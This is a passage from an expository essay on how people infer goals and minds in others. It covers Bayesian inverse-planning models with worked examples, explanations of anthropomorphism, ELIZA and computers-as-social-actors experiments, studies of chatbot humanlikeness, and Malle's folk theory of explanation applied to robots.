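The observer also needs a rule for how agents choose. Baker and colleagues assumed that an agent usually takes the best action but sometimes makes a mistake, and that bad mistakes are rarer than small ones. In their model, the agent chooses each action with probability proportional to exp(β × utility), where utility is benefit minus cost. When β is 0, the agent chooses at random, and as β grows, it picks the best action more reliably.

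Suppose a shape stands at a fork. If it turns left, it can reach a ball in 2 steps and a door in 6. If it turns right, these distances are reversed. Each step costs 1, and β is 0.5. For a shape that wants the ball, turning left has a weight of exp(−0.5 × 2), or about 0.37, and turning right has a weight of exp(−0.5 × 6), or about 0.05. It will turn left with probability 0.37/(0.37 + 0.05), which is 0.88. A shape that wants the door will turn left with probability 0.12.

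If the shape turns left and the observer thought both goals equally likely beforehand, the probability that it wants the ball is now 0.88. If somebody puts the shape back at the fork and it turns left again, she compares 0.88 × 0.88 with 0.12 × 0.12, and the probability rises to 0.98.

How much she learns depends on β. If β were 0, the shape would turn left half the time whatever its goal, and she would learn nothing. If β were 2, a single turn would make her more than 99.9% sure of its goal. Researchers still use this rule. For example, *Adaptive Social Learning using Theory of Mind* (2025) applies it to the estimated cost of reaching each goal.

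### Does a simple cue do as well?

People may not need any of this, and may just assume that a thing wants whatever it is moving towards. Baker and colleagues tested this idea against three versions of their own model. In the first, the agent has one fixed goal; in the second, it can change its goal on the way; and in the third, it may have an intermediate goal to reach before the final one.

In the first experiment, 16 people watched videos that they were told showed intelligent aliens, each heading for one of three marked places in a room with a wall. The video paused partway, and participants rated how likely each place was to be the goal. In a second experiment, another 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw an alien walk to a target up to four times, then predicted its path from a new starting point. The table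 shows how closely each model's predictions correlated with people's average ratings, where 1 would be a perfect correlation.

| Model | Goal during the walk | Goal in hindsight | Future path |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Goal can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Goal with a possible stop | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest movement only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The simple cue did almost as well as the best model in the first two experiments. Most aliens took fairly direct routes, so their latest step pointed to the same goal as their whole path. The cue failed when an alien's earlier movements mattered. In some videos, the alien walked around the wall even though a gap in it offered a short cut to place B. Just afterwards, its latest steps fitted A and B equally well, but people rated A nearly twice as likely because an alien heading for B would have used the gap.

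The cue was much worse at predicting the path from a new starting point. When an alien kept detouring through the same spot, people expected it to go there again, much as we conclude that a neighbour who always takes the long way home is stopping at a shop. They were more confident when the detour was longer or they had seen it from several starting points.

The very high correlations describe the average of a small group, so we can learn little from them about how any one person reasons. The version of the model that best matched people's judgements also changed from one experiment to another. Baker and colleagues suggest that people choose the kind of goal that best explains everything they have seen so far. Consistent with this, the best-matching version in each experiment was also the one that best explained the aliens' movements there.

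Later studies extended the comparison beyond mazes. In *Help or Hinder* (2009), Ullman, Baker and colleagues applied the model to pairs of agents in which one may be trying to help the other up a hill or stop it from climbing. In *A computational framework for understanding embodied plans* (2026), people watched an agent make one move with building blocks and judged which of two structures it was making. A model based on planning matched their judgements significantly better than a simple heuristic did. People can also infer mental states without seeing any movement. For example, an open door suggests that somebody left in a hurry. Lopez-Brau, Kwon and Jara-Ettinger found in *Mental state inference from indirect evidence through Bayesian event reconstruction* that a model that reconstructs the person's actions again did better than one based on cues.

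### Adding beliefs

The aliens could see the whole room, so the observer did not have to infer what they believed. *Rational quantitative attribution of beliefs, desires and percepts in human mentalizing* (Baker, Jara-Ettinger and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent who can see only part of the scene. A hungry student leaves his office and sees a Korean food truck. He walks past it and around a building, where he finds a Lebanese truck, then turns back and goes to the Korean one. People who watched this concluded that he liked Mexican food best and had thought a Mexican truck might be behind the building.

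The Mexican truck appears nowhere in the scene, so the student was never moving towards it. An observer can infer that he wanted it only by considering his beliefs and desires together. Baker and colleagues' model does this by assuming that the student sees whatever is in his line of sight, updates his beliefs accordingly and then takes the easiest route to what he likes. The model assigns a probability to each combination of beliefs and desires according to how well it predicts his path.

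Across 73 such scenarios, the model's predictions correlated with people's judgements at 0.91 for desires and 0.78 for beliefs. A model based on motion cues reached only 0.62 for desires but did almost as well for beliefs, at 0.77. However, the researchers had fitted ten weights in the motion-cue model to people's ratings, and most of its predictions fell into two clusters, so it captured the broad differences between scenarios but few of the finer ones. When they removed false beliefs from their own model, it could no longer predict people's judgements about beliefs.

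In another experiment, 176 people had to work out where three food carts stood from the path of someone who could see them. The full model reached 0.91 and the cues only 0.61, so cues seem to be enough for many everyday judgements but not all. Both views could be partly right, since Baker and colleagues suggest that the mind may learn quick short cuts that approximate the full calculation.

### When there is no aim

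The instructions in the 2009 experiments stated that the shapes were intelligent and had goals. Baker and colleagues acknowledged this, and left it to a further model to determine whether a thing is an agent at all. The worked example made the same assumption. The observer considered only the ball and the door, so the two probabilities had to add up to 1 however the shape moved.

Suppose she now allows that the shape may have no aim, in which case it turns left with probability 0.5. She gives this a prior of 0.9, and gives the ball and the door 0.05 each. The shape turns left twice. For no aim, she multiplies 0.9 by 0.5 twice and gets 0.225. For the ball, she multiplies 0.05 by 0.88 twice and gets 0.039, and for the door she gets less than 0.001. After scaling, the probability of no aim is still about 0.85, and that of the ball is about 0.15.

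The same two turns made the first observer 98% sure that the shape wanted the ball. Both observers calculated correctly, and they differ only in the possibilities they considered. An observer who never considers that the shape might have no aim will always conclude that it has one. The second observer did consider this, and it will take six left turns in a row before she thinks the shape is more likely to want the ball than to have no aim.

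Behaviour without an aim can also be regular. Suppose a fault makes the shape turn left every time. A shape that wants the ball turns left with probability 0.88, so a long run of left turns is slightly better evidence of the fault than of the wish. To tell them apart, the observer could swap the ball and the door. A shape that wants the ball should now usually turn right, while the faulty one will keep turning left. Gergely and Csibra ran this sort of test when they removed the obstacle. But an observer who considers only goals, and allows them to change, will conclude that the faulty shape now wants the door instead of the ball.

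Beliefs give an observer even more ways to explain what she sees. Jern, Derrow-Pinion and Piergiovanni, in *A computational framework for understanding the roles of simplicity and rational support*, imagine a woman called Lori who sits next to Alice and far from Carol at a meeting. Lori may like Alice or dislike Carol. She may also have wanted to sit near Carol but not known where Carol would be. Almost any seat is a sensible choice if Lori has a suitable false belief. In their experiments, people preferred explanations that made the behaviour rational. When the explanations differed in the person's preferences, participants also favoured simple ones. Jern and colleagues point out that such an explanation can be wrong if the observer's information is false or incomplete.

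An observer can also correctly infer that an agent has a goal but mistake what it is. If the shape is heading for a window just beyond the ball, an observer who has not thought of the window will conclude that the ball is its goal. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes inference within a known set of goals from inference that has to consider goals outside that set. It argues that people need the second kind because they regularly meet behaviour whose workings they cannot see.

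The inference is sound when the agent chooses efficient means to its goals and its actual goal is among those the observer considers. Someone walking to lunch usually meets both conditions. Baker and colleagues suggest that people may assume others are rational even in situations where they plan badly. Their test could not show how people handle such behaviour, because they left out five of their 78 scenarios as inconsistent with a rational agent.

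A robot that learns by trial and error is harder to interpret, because some of its movements are only attempts to find out what works. In *Can you see how I learn?* (2025), people watched such robots and described what they thought was happening. Many of their answers included a goal, such as completing the task, doing it better or learning about the surroundings. But some observers considered that the robot might not have a goal, and one wrote, "I'm not sure this robot has any idea of a goal in mind".

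## What makes people see a mind in a thing

People differ in how readily they consider that a thing may have no aim, and the same person may scold a frozen laptop in the morning and treat it as office equipment by the afternoon. The eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume wrote of a "universal tendency among mankind to conceive all beings like themselves". Waytz (2013), in *Making Meaning by Seeing Human*, quotes this line and thinks Hume exaggerated. Waytz argues that nearly everyone can see minds, but that people apply this ability to nonhuman things only when something triggers it.

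### Knowledge, control and company

In *On seeing human*, Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo proposed that how much a person anthropomorphises a thing depends mainly on three factors. The first is how readily knowledge about humans comes to mind and how well it seems to fit the thing. The second is the person's wish to understand and predict what the thing does, which psychologists call effectance motivation. The third is the person's wish for company, or sociality motivation.

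People know more about being human than about being anything else, so knowledge about humans comes to mind easily. Waytz describes anthropomorphism as a form of induction, in which someone who knows little about a thing fills the gaps with what she knows about people, above all about herself. Young children in industrialised cities, for example, attribute human capacities to animals before they have learned much biology.

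Adults have usually learned better explanations, but using them takes some effort. Waytz cites an experiment in which Kelemen and Rosset (2009) put adults under mental load, leaving them less capacity for careful reasoning about causes. The adults became more willing to explain natural events by a purpose, such as by saying that the sun shines to nurture life. This is rather indirect evidence about minds, since a purpose need not involve a desire.

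When a thing has human features, what people know about humans seems to apply to it. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me*, an article about Epley's research, gives eyes and a voice as examples of features that can bring to mind people's idea of a human. Movement that looks directed at a goal presumably does the same.

### Gadgets that misbehave

Researchers have done many experiments on the wish to predict and control. In 2010, Waytz and colleagues found that the more often people said their computer malfunctioned, the more they thought of it as having a mind. This is only a correlation, and someone who already sees a mind in her laptop may be quicker to remember its faults.

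In each of three further experiments, participants attributed more mental states to gadgets and robots that behaved unpredictably than to those that behaved predictably. The researchers also recorded brain activity and found that regions associated with thinking about other minds were more active when people evaluated unpredictable things. Epley, quoted by Chicago Booth, says such findings suggest that perceiving a mind in an object "may not be mere metaphor". These findings are weaker evidence than they sound, because a brain region can be active for more than one reason.

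In another experiment, everyone watched videos of a robot, and the researchers offered a randomly chosen group money for predicting what it would do. That group anthropomorphised the robot more. This is the best test of whether wanting to predict the robot makes people anthropomorphise it, because the researchers changed people's reason to predict it and not how predictable it was. But the group offered money probably also watched more closely, which could explain some of the difference.

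Waytz reviews similar results from other experiments. Eyssel and colleagues (2011) found that people who expected to meet an unpredictable robot anthropomorphised it more than people who expected a predictable one. Epley and colleagues (2008) showed people a video of two dogs, and viewers rated the dog that moved less predictably as more humanlike. Viewers with a strong general desire for control rated both dogs as more humanlike. Morewedge (2009) had people play games for money against an unknown opponent. They were more likely to think the opponent was an intentional agent, rather than a mindless computer, when they lost or got an unfair share.

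Barrett and Johnson (2003) showed people marbles moved by an electromagnet. People who controlled the magnet rarely attributed intentions to the marbles, while those without control did so significantly more often. Waytz interprets this as an effect of control. But the people who controlled the magnet also knew what was moving the marbles, so they may have had a better explanation for the movement.

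One of the results about control has not held up well in later experiments. Waytz suggests that people who lack control might anthropomorphise because they look harder for patterns, and cites Whitson and Galinsky (2008). Whitson and Galinsky found that people who were made to feel a loss of control, for example by random feedback on a task, more often saw objects in images of fuzzy dots. But when van Elk and Lodder (2018) manipulated people's sense of control in a series of experiments, their participants did not see more illusory patterns. This is a problem for one explanation of the gadget results, but not for the results themselves.

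People in these experiments seem to attribute more of a mind to a machine when it malfunctions, even though Dennett warned that the intentional stance cannot predict a malfunction. Doing so may at least make them feel better informed. Waytz and colleagues showed people moving shapes, a puppy, a mobile alarm clock and a humanoid robot, and asked them to write about two of these in human terms and the other two objectively. Participants felt better able to understand and predict the two they had described in human terms. Waytz accepts that this feeling may be an illusion of control, and asks whether treating a chess computer as a person makes anyone more likely to beat it.

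### Loneliness

The evidence that wanting company leads people to see minds in things comes mostly from studies of lonely people. Epley and colleagues found in 2008 that lonelier people were more likely to anthropomorphise pets they knew well. Loneliness may not be the cause, since lonely people may also spend more time with their pets and have more to say about them.

Later work makes it more likely that loneliness causes people to anthropomorphise. Bartz, Tchalova and Fenerci (2016) replicated the link in 178 people, and found that participants who were reminded of a close, supportive relationship then anthropomorphised less. However, anxiety about relationships predicted anthropomorphism better than loneliness did, so the motive may be more a worry about losing people than a lack of them.

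### False alarms and missed predators

Another account is evolutionary. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, trace it to two scholars of religion, Stewart Guthrie and Justin Barrett. Barrett proposed that humans have a "hyperactive agency detection device", a mental mechanism that is too quick to detect agents. It could have helped our ancestors survive because mistaking a bush in the wind for a predator is much less dangerous than mistaking a predator for a bush.

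Suppose that a rustle in the grass comes from a predator once in every 100 times. Running away costs 1 unit of effort and always works, while staying put when there is a predator costs 500. Over 100 rustles, someone who always runs pays 100 units. Someone who never runs pays 500, all on one occasion. So it is better to run every time, even though 99 of the 100 alarms are false. In general, running pays when

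p × L > c

where p is the probability of a predator, L is the cost of staying put when there is one, and c is the cost of running. With the costs above, running pays whenever p is greater than 1 in 500. If predators caused only one rustle in 1,000, it would be better to stay put.

The argument is sound about when to run, but it does not cover what to believe. A person can run from a rustling bush while correctly thinking that the noise was almost certainly the wind. Evolution could therefore have made people jumpy without making them see agents everywhere. It also explains at most why people detect an agent, since a person can run from a leopard without supposing that it is jealous or lonely. Lisdorf's variant, which Freire and colleagues also describe, is meant to fill this gap with a proposed mechanism that overdetects intentions and purposes when events are ambiguous.

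Critics object that there is little direct evidence for such a device. If it evolved to protect people from predators, danger should make it more sensitive. Maij, van Schie and van Elk (2019) tested this by putting people in threatening situations, and found little sign that threat made them detect more agents. The wolfpack effect is the kind of false alarm the theory predicts, but an unbiased detector might make the same mistake, because viewers see the randomly moving darts as hunters only when the darts point at the disc, which is usually good evidence of pursuit.

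A predator-detection mechanism that everyone shares would also do little to explain why anthropomorphism varies with loneliness, or with a cash reward for predicting a robot's behavior. The three-factor theory explains more of this variation without needing such a mechanism.

### ELIZA and the polite computer user

In 1966, Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, published ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations. It searched the user's sentences for keywords and fitted them into ready-made replies. Its best-known version imitated a psychotherapist, so a user who mentioned her mother might get a request to say more about her family. Weizenbaum chose this role because a therapist can keep asking questions without seeming ignorant.

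People's reactions to ELIZA alarmed Weizenbaum, who had written the program. They confided in it, and his secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room while she used it. Researchers now speak of the "ELIZA effect", which Freire and colleagues define as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. But the secretary may have wanted privacy without thinking that the program understood her, as someone writing in a diary might.

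In the 1990s, Byron Reeves, Clifford Nass and their colleagues at Stanford University ran controlled experiments on people's social responses to computers and concluded that people treat computers as social actors. *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) describes one of the first experiments, published in 1994. It relied on a common form of politeness, in which people evaluate an interviewer more kindly when the interviewer asks for the evaluation than when somebody else does.

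Students first used a computer to study 20 facts about American culture, such as how many teenagers kiss on a first date, and then took a 12-question test. The computer marked the same eight answers right for every student and displayed praise for its own teaching. Ten students then rated the session on that computer, and ten others rated it on an identical one in the next room. Those who used the same computer gave more positive ratings, averaging 5.6 on the researchers' index against 4.5 for the others. Their ratings also varied less, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies.

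This result was striking because the researchers had removed nearly everything that might suggest a person. The program had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I". The students were also experienced computer users.

Reeves and Nass explained such results by evolution. For most of human history, only living creatures, and mostly humans, showed rich social behaviour, so people developed quick, automatic responses to it. A computer that gives praise sets off the same responses. Nass and Moon (2000) also attributed the results to mindless habit. People have practised manners so often that a few familiar cues start the routine, and they don't stop to consider that the computer has no feelings to hurt. Nass and Moon rejected the idea that participants believed the computer had feelings, since participants denied that computers should be treated this way.

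If they are right, people can be polite to a machine without forming any view about its mind. Later researchers have therefore tried to measure deliberate ("mindful") and automatic ("mindless") anthropomorphism separately. *Will you donate money to a chatbot?* (2024) reports an experiment with 76 people in which giving the chatbot a persona did not increase mindful anthropomorphism. The persona's effect on mindless anthropomorphism depended on whether the chatbot appealed to logic or to emotion, but was not significant with either appeal alone. An experiment this small could easily have missed a modest effect.

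### When the politeness disappeared

Heyselaar repeated the 1994 experiment in 2022 with 132 people, mostly young women, at Radboud University in the Netherlands. The tutoring, test, praise and questions followed the original scripts. Both groups gave an average rating of 5.7, and their ratings varied equally. The original experiment had compared only 20 people. The new one could still have missed a small difference, but not one close to the size of the original difference.

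Heyselaar's explanation is that people respond socially only to technology that is new to them. In the early 1990s, even people who used computers daily mostly wrote documents and e-mail on them, and a computer that praised its own work was a novelty. Heyselaar sees a similar pattern in other experiments, which found social responses to a talking navigation system in 2005 and to a lost robot asking for help in 2016, but not to robots in 2021. A text chatbot in 2003 doesn't fit the pattern, because it also failed to produce the effect even though chatbots were probably still new to people then.

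There are other possible explanations. People in 2022 may have assumed that the two computers shared data over a network, and so been equally polite to both. The difference in 1994 may also have been partly or wholly due to chance, since experiments with 10 people per group often give results that larger ones do not confirm. If so, there may have been no effect to wear off. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to repeat the experiment with people of varying familiarity with the machine, and make clear that the computers are not connected.

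Heyselaar's suggestion that people may stop treating chatbots and robots as social actors within a generation goes well beyond the data. The 1994 computer offered almost no cues apart from praise, while a current chatbot produces fluent language about whatever the user brings up. Familiarity doesn't seem to have removed the impression so far. In the ten-country study described below, heavy and light users of AI found a chatbot about equally humanlike. But this doesn't show what will happen over 30 years, and some heavy users may have liked humanlike chatbots to begin with.

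The failed replication also tested only politeness. Someone may tell a computer that its lesson was dull and still say it "thinks" she needs more practice.

### What language adds

For a long time, only people could hold a varied conversation. Freire and colleagues note that Descartes thought using words appropriately in any situation was the only reliable outward sign of thought, and that Alan Turing proposed judging machines by typed conversation. They use "linguistic pareidolia" to mean seeing a mind in humanlike text that is not enough evidence of one, much as people see faces in clouds. They also cite the philosophers Cappelen and Dever, who think the impression of talking to someone soon fades with ELIZA but persists with a language model.

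For *Humanlike AI Design Increases Anthropomorphism but Yields Divergent Outcomes*, Schimmelpfennig, Diaz and colleagues (2025) had 1,100 people in ten countries talk with OpenAI's GPT-4o for about four minutes about everyday topics such as food. The participants knew it was a chatbot. Afterwards, 68% rated it somewhat or completely humanlike. When asked what had made it seem human or not, 32% mentioned how the conversation flowed, 24% whether it understood their point of view and 23% how fast it replied. Fewer than 0.5% mentioned consciousness, although 75% had rated the chatbot as conscious when asked about it directly.

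People may be wrong about what influenced them, so in the second experiment the researchers varied the chatbot. They had 2,400 people in six countries talk to one of four versions, which had one, both or neither of two sets of features. The first set was a human name, emoji, an informal tone and a more human typing speed. The second was warmth, empathy and friendly follow-up questions. On a five-point scale, people rated the version with both sets 0.39 points more humanlike than the version with neither. Each set alone added about 0.2 points. Alone or together, the sets did not significantly change how conscious, intelligent or competent the chatbot seemed.

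The feature users mentioned most was the ability to carry on a conversation, but all four versions were the same model and equally able to do this. That could be why such different designs produced a fairly small difference in ratings.

Where people lived made a larger difference. In the first experiment, the average rating was 3.98 across Indonesia, Mexico, India, Nigeria, Egypt and Brazil, and 3.29 across the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Cultural beliefs may be part of the reason. Freire and colleagues describe a study in which people who believed more in spirits in nature also anthropomorphised robots more. East Asian participants with these beliefs tended to attribute thought to the robots, while Western participants with them tended to attribute emotion.

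A chatbot's warmth seems to affect how human people find it more than its competence does. In *Anthropomorphism and Trust in Human-Large Language Model interactions* (Kadambi, D'Elia and colleagues, 2026), 115 people, mostly students, each held 18 conversations with chatbots. For about half of the participants, the researchers instructed the chatbot to show minimal, medium or maximal warmth and competence. Moving from minimal to maximal warmth raised ratings of humanlikeness by 1.3 points on a seven-point scale, while competence had no significant effect. The other participants met chatbots with different levels of empathy. Chatbots that seemed to share the user's feelings gained about half a point, and those that seemed to understand the user's feelings gained slightly less. Nearly all of these gains came between the minimal and medium levels, so the experiment may mainly show that an unusually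 cold chatbot seems like a machine, rather than that extra warmth makes an ordinary one seem human.

How a chatbot writes also seems to matter more than what it looks like. In *Anthropomorphism on Risk Perception*, Reani, He and Bao (2026) gave 1,256 people investment advice from a simulated AI adviser. They varied its picture (a man's photo or a computer), its name ("David" or a code) and its style (friendly with small talk, or distant and procedural). The friendly style raised ratings of humanlikeness by 0.29 points on a seven-point scale. The photo raised them by 0.20, which was borderline significant, and the name made no difference. Differences between the eight designs accounted for less than 2% of the variation in ratings, and the rest was among people who saw the same design.

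Language models also write in the first person. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2025) counted humanlike features in GPT-4o's replies and found far more first-person pronouns than any other sign of personhood. But in an experiment by Cohn and colleagues, which Freire and colleagues review, people did not anthropomorphise the system more when its replies used the word "I". The words that follow "I" may matter more. "I need to approach this with care", an example from *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026), also expresses a concern.

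Most of these experiments measured people's impressions after short conversations. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) followed 2,028 British adults who talked to an AI for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make five versions, ranging from one that was cold and formal to one that was warm and acted eager for a relationship. The warmer versions joked, simulated emotions and claimed to have had experiences of their own.

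After the four weeks, people who talked to the warmer versions scored 11 percentage points higher than those who talked to the colder versions on a measure of how conscious AI seemed to them. Talking about personal matters instead of politics added about 5 points, and giving the model access to earlier conversations added about as much. The wish for company could explain some of this, but so could the model's language, because the warmer and colder versions differed in their claims about an inner life as well as in friendliness.

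Novelty explains only part of what happened over the month. The warmer versions became less engaging as the weeks passed, as Heyselaar might have predicted, but within the first week users came to see them as more like a friend and less like a tool, and this did not change significantly afterwards. Users of the warmer versions also ended the month about 5 points more inclined to believe that AI really is conscious, although most participants still thought it was not. In a separate group who had only one conversation and answered the same questions a month later, the warmer versions had no significant effect on this belief.

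## How people explain what people and robots do

When a robot does something odd, people ask why, and the answers they give and expect show how far they apply folk psychology to machines. The psychologist Bertram Malle developed a detailed theory of how people explain one another's behavior. Researchers have since applied it to robots, and Alon Jacovi and colleagues have used it to study how people misread machine explanations.

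### Reasons and causes

The same words can give two kinds of explanation. Malle, Knobe and Nelson show this in *Actor–Observer Asymmetries in Explanations of Behavior* (2007) with a pair of sentences like "Anne studied all night because she wanted to do well" and "Anne was nervous because she wanted to do well." In the first, Anne chose to study in order to do well. In the second, her wish to do well made her nervous without her choosing it, and perhaps without her noticing the connection.

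According to Malle's theory, people explain behaviour differently depending on whether they think it was intentional. They explain unintentional behaviour by its causes, much as they would explain why a branch fell. They usually explain intentional behaviour by the agent's reasons, meaning the beliefs and desires for which she acted. Sometimes they explain where those reasons came from, such as her character or upbringing, which Malle calls the causal history of reasons. *Towards Explainable Goal Recognition Using Weight of Evidence (WoE)* (2024) also includes enabling factors in its summary of the theory. People sometimes mention these to explain how the agent managed to do something, rather than why she tried.

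All of these can apply to a single action by a robot. In *Effective Explanations for Belief-Desire-Intention Robots*, Wang, Calandra and Klös (2025) imagine a user who tells a household robot to move some dirty cups from a table into the dishwasher. The table is nearer, so she expects the robot to fetch the cups first, but it goes to the dishwasher and opens the door.

| Kind of explanation | Why did the robot open the dishwasher? |
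|---|---|
| Desire reason | It wants to put the cups away. |
| Belief reason | It thinks it can't open the door with its hands full. |
| Causal history of reasons | Its designers trained it to clear a space before picking things up. |
| Enabling factor | Its gripper fits the handle. |
| Cause, if the door opened by accident | Its arm caught on the handle. |

The user learns what the robot is trying to achieve from the desire reason, and what it takes to be true from the belief reason. Often one implies the other, so it makes little difference which she hears. But here she already knows about the cups, because she gave the order, and only the belief reason explains why the robot went to the dishwasher first. Malle and colleagues note that belief reasons tend to carry such details of a decision, including the options the agent rejected. Belief reasons also draw attention to the agent's thinking,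 while desire reasons draw it to what the agent lacks.

People can give either kind of reason with or without a mental verb. "It wants to put the cups away" becomes "to put the cups away", and "it thinks the door is closed" becomes "the door is closed". Malle and colleagues treat the two versions as the same hypothesis about why the agent acted, but the wording can still leave a listener with different impressions. A driver who hears that the app sent her off the motorway "because it thinks the A3 is closed" may wonder whether it is right, whereas "because the A3 is closed" doesn't suggest that the app could be wrong.

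A reason explanation assumes that the agent was aware of the reason. "Anne invited Ben to dinner because he had helped her paint her room" makes no sense if Anne didn't know that he had helped. A reason explanation also assumes that the action was sensible given the agent's beliefs and desires, which Dennett's intentional stance also assumes. An explanation that gives the causal history of reasons makes neither assumption. Someone who says that Kim didn't vote because she is lazy doesn't mean that Kim thought, "I am lazy, so I shouldn't vote."

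Psychologists had long sorted explanations by whether they mention the person or the situation. This division was the basis for a well-known claim that people explain their own behaviour by the situation and other people's by their character. Malle and colleagues report that an analysis of 173 studies found an average difference close to zero. Their own six studies found that people explain their own behaviour differently from other people's in the choices that Malle's theory describes: whether to give reasons or the causal history of those reasons, whether to mention beliefs or desires, and whether to use a mental verb. This matters for machines because a robot that explains its own action does so as the actor, whereas most research on robots has studied how observers explain what robots do.

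### Ellis bakes a cake

*Folk-Psychological Interpretation of Human vs. Humanoid Robot Behavior* (Thellman, Silvervarg and Ziemke, 2017) directly compared how people explain the behaviour of a person and a robot. Ninety Swedish-speaking university students saw pictures of a character called Ellis in a kitchen, each with a sentence describing what was happening. Ellis was a woman for 47 of the students and a humanoid robot for the other 43. Four of the eight behaviours were good and four were bad, and they included mopping the floor, making a fantastic cake, burning a cake, breaking a glass and lying about having cooked dinner. On seven-point scales, the students rated how intentional, controllable and desirable each behaviour was, then how plausible each of seven causes was as an explanation. The causes came from a theory of everyday explanation other than Malle's and included a conscious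 goal, a disposition and an uncontrollable event.

The students rated the woman's behaviour and the robot's as almost equally intentional on average (4.14 and 4.16). They thought the robot had somewhat less control than the woman (4.08 against 4.61), and the gap was widest for lying and for being happy in the kitchen. They also rated the causes of the behaviour mostly alike for the two. Only 12 of the 56 comparisons (seven causes for each of eight behaviours, though the paper gives the total as 58) showed a statistically significant difference, all of moderate size.

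Nine of the 12 differences concerned goals and dispositions. For five of the eight behaviours, the students rated a disposition as a more plausible explanation for the woman than for the robot, by about one point each time. The Swedish word they read for "disposition" can also mean "personality trait", so they may simply have been reluctant to say a robot has a personality.

The differences over goals depended on whether the behaviour was good or bad. A conscious goal seemed a better explanation of the fantastic cake when the woman had baked it than when the robot had. When Ellis burned the cake, broke the glass or felt frustrated, a goal seemed a better explanation for the robot. Thellman and colleagues contradict themselves about whether people also rated bad behaviour as more intentional in the robot, but their averages of about 3.3 for the robot and 2.9 for the woman imply that people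 did. The researchers suggest that people may see robots as more malevolent. A simpler explanation is that people know a woman hardly ever burns a cake on purpose and are less sure about a robot. Even for the robot, people rated a goal only 2.3 out of 7 as an explanation of the burned cake.

The experiment is better evidence that people accept the same explanations for robots as for humans than that they think of them unprompted, because the students rated causes that the researchers had supplied. Some descriptions also settled part of the question in advance. For example, saying that someone lied already implies that they did it on purpose. Thellman and colleagues call the students' agreement about the robot "excellent", but their measure describes how stable the average of the whole group is. For ratings of the robot's control it was 0.88, which corresponds to only about 0.15 for individual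 students, so two students could easily have disagreed.

*People's Explanations of Robot Behavior Subtly Reveal Mental State Inferences* (de Graaf and Malle, 2019) examines what people say unprompted when they explain matched behaviours of humans and robots. In a later paper, *The challenges of first- and second-order belief reasoning in explainable human-robot interaction*, Thellman and de Graaf summarise the evidence from this comparison and the Ellis experiment as showing that people spontaneously use the same explanatory tools for robots as for humans, including beliefs, desires and the causal history of reasons. But robots also require a category that hardly applies to people, and de Graaf and Malle proposed one for explanations that refer to the robot's program. "It was programmed to" has no close human equivalent, though it resembles explaining Kim's failure to vote by her family's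 lack of interest in politics. Both explanations describe what shaped the agent and leave out what the agent took into account.

### What people want to hear

A correct explanation can still be a poor answer. Miller's review of the social sciences, *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, identifies four features of explanations between people that Miller thinks designers of explainable AI had neglected.

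Explanations are contrastive, which means that someone who asks why a thing happened usually wants to know why it happened instead of something else. A user who asks why the robot opened the dishwasher may mean "instead of fetching the cups first", and the answer is that its hands would then have been too full to open the door. If she means "instead of the cupboard", the answer is that the cups are dirty. Her question is worded the same way in both cases, so the robot has to infer which alternative she means.

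Explanations are also selective. The robot opened the door because of the order it received, the position of the handle, the charge in its battery and many other things. Nobody wants the whole list, so people pick one or two causes, based partly on what was unusual and partly on what they think the listener cares about.

Explanations are also social. People fit them to what the listener already knows, so a technician and a grandmother may need different answers about the same dishwasher.

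Finally, people care more about causes than about probabilities. If a robot says "I open the dishwasher first on 90% of occasions", that may be true, but the user is left wondering why. Even when probabilities matter to whether something is true, a statistical pattern is an unsatisfying explanation unless it comes with its cause.

### Should machines give reasons?

In 2017, Maartje de Graaf, who studies how people interact with robots, and Malle argued that machines should explain themselves as people do. According to *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, they reasoned that people assign humanlike traits to artificial agents, and so will expect those agents to explain themselves using the same framework people use for human behaviour. De Graaf and Malle concluded that a robot should give reasons for its intentional actions, in terms of beliefs and desires.

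Thellman and de Graaf list what a robot would need to do to explain its own behaviour. It would have to tell its intentional actions from accidents, so that it could give reasons for the actions and causes for the accidents. It would have to identify the specific desire behind an action, since knowing only that it had some desire explains nothing. It would have to refer to objects in terms a person could follow, even though it perceives the room differently, speak at the right moment, and have some idea of what its listener already knows. *Causal explanations for robot decisions and beliefs* (2026) adds that the robot must find the causes of its behaviour within a long sequence of decisions, while allowing for noise and uncertainty.

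The argument goes from how people explain robots' behavior to how they expect robots to explain it, and then to how robots should explain it. Each step could fail. People might say that a robot "thinks" as a convenient shorthand and still be surprised to hear the robot say this about itself. They might also expect one kind of explanation but find another more useful. Recent experiments have tested parts of this argument.

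### Three robots and a row of chores

Kopecka and Such (2025), in *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations*, tested whether people expect robots to mention mental states. They showed 180 British adults a picture of one of three robots, which they described as an autonomous helper for household chores. The robots were a one-armed Toyota machine, which scores about 10 out of 100 on a standard scale of humanlike appearance; Nao, a small humanoid that scores 46; and Nadine, which looks very much like a woman and scores 97. Participants read descriptions of ten chores the robot had done and wrote the explanation they would expect it to give for each, producing 1,800 explanations in total.

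Most of the explanations participants expected from the robots involved a mental capacity, whichever robot they saw. The share was 64% even for the Toyota machine, an arm on wheels, compared with 72% for Nao and 74% for Nadine. Robots that looked more humanlike drew more such explanations, and the correlation was statistically significant but weak (0.18).

These shares depend on a broad definition of "mental". Kopecka and Such counted "The fridge was empty" as mental because the robot must have perceived the fridge, and "To keep the plant healthy" because it states a desire without the verb. Malle would call these unmarked reasons, so counting them makes sense as a test of his theory. But someone who sees the robot as a clever appliance could write either sentence, just as she might say the heating came on because the room was cold.

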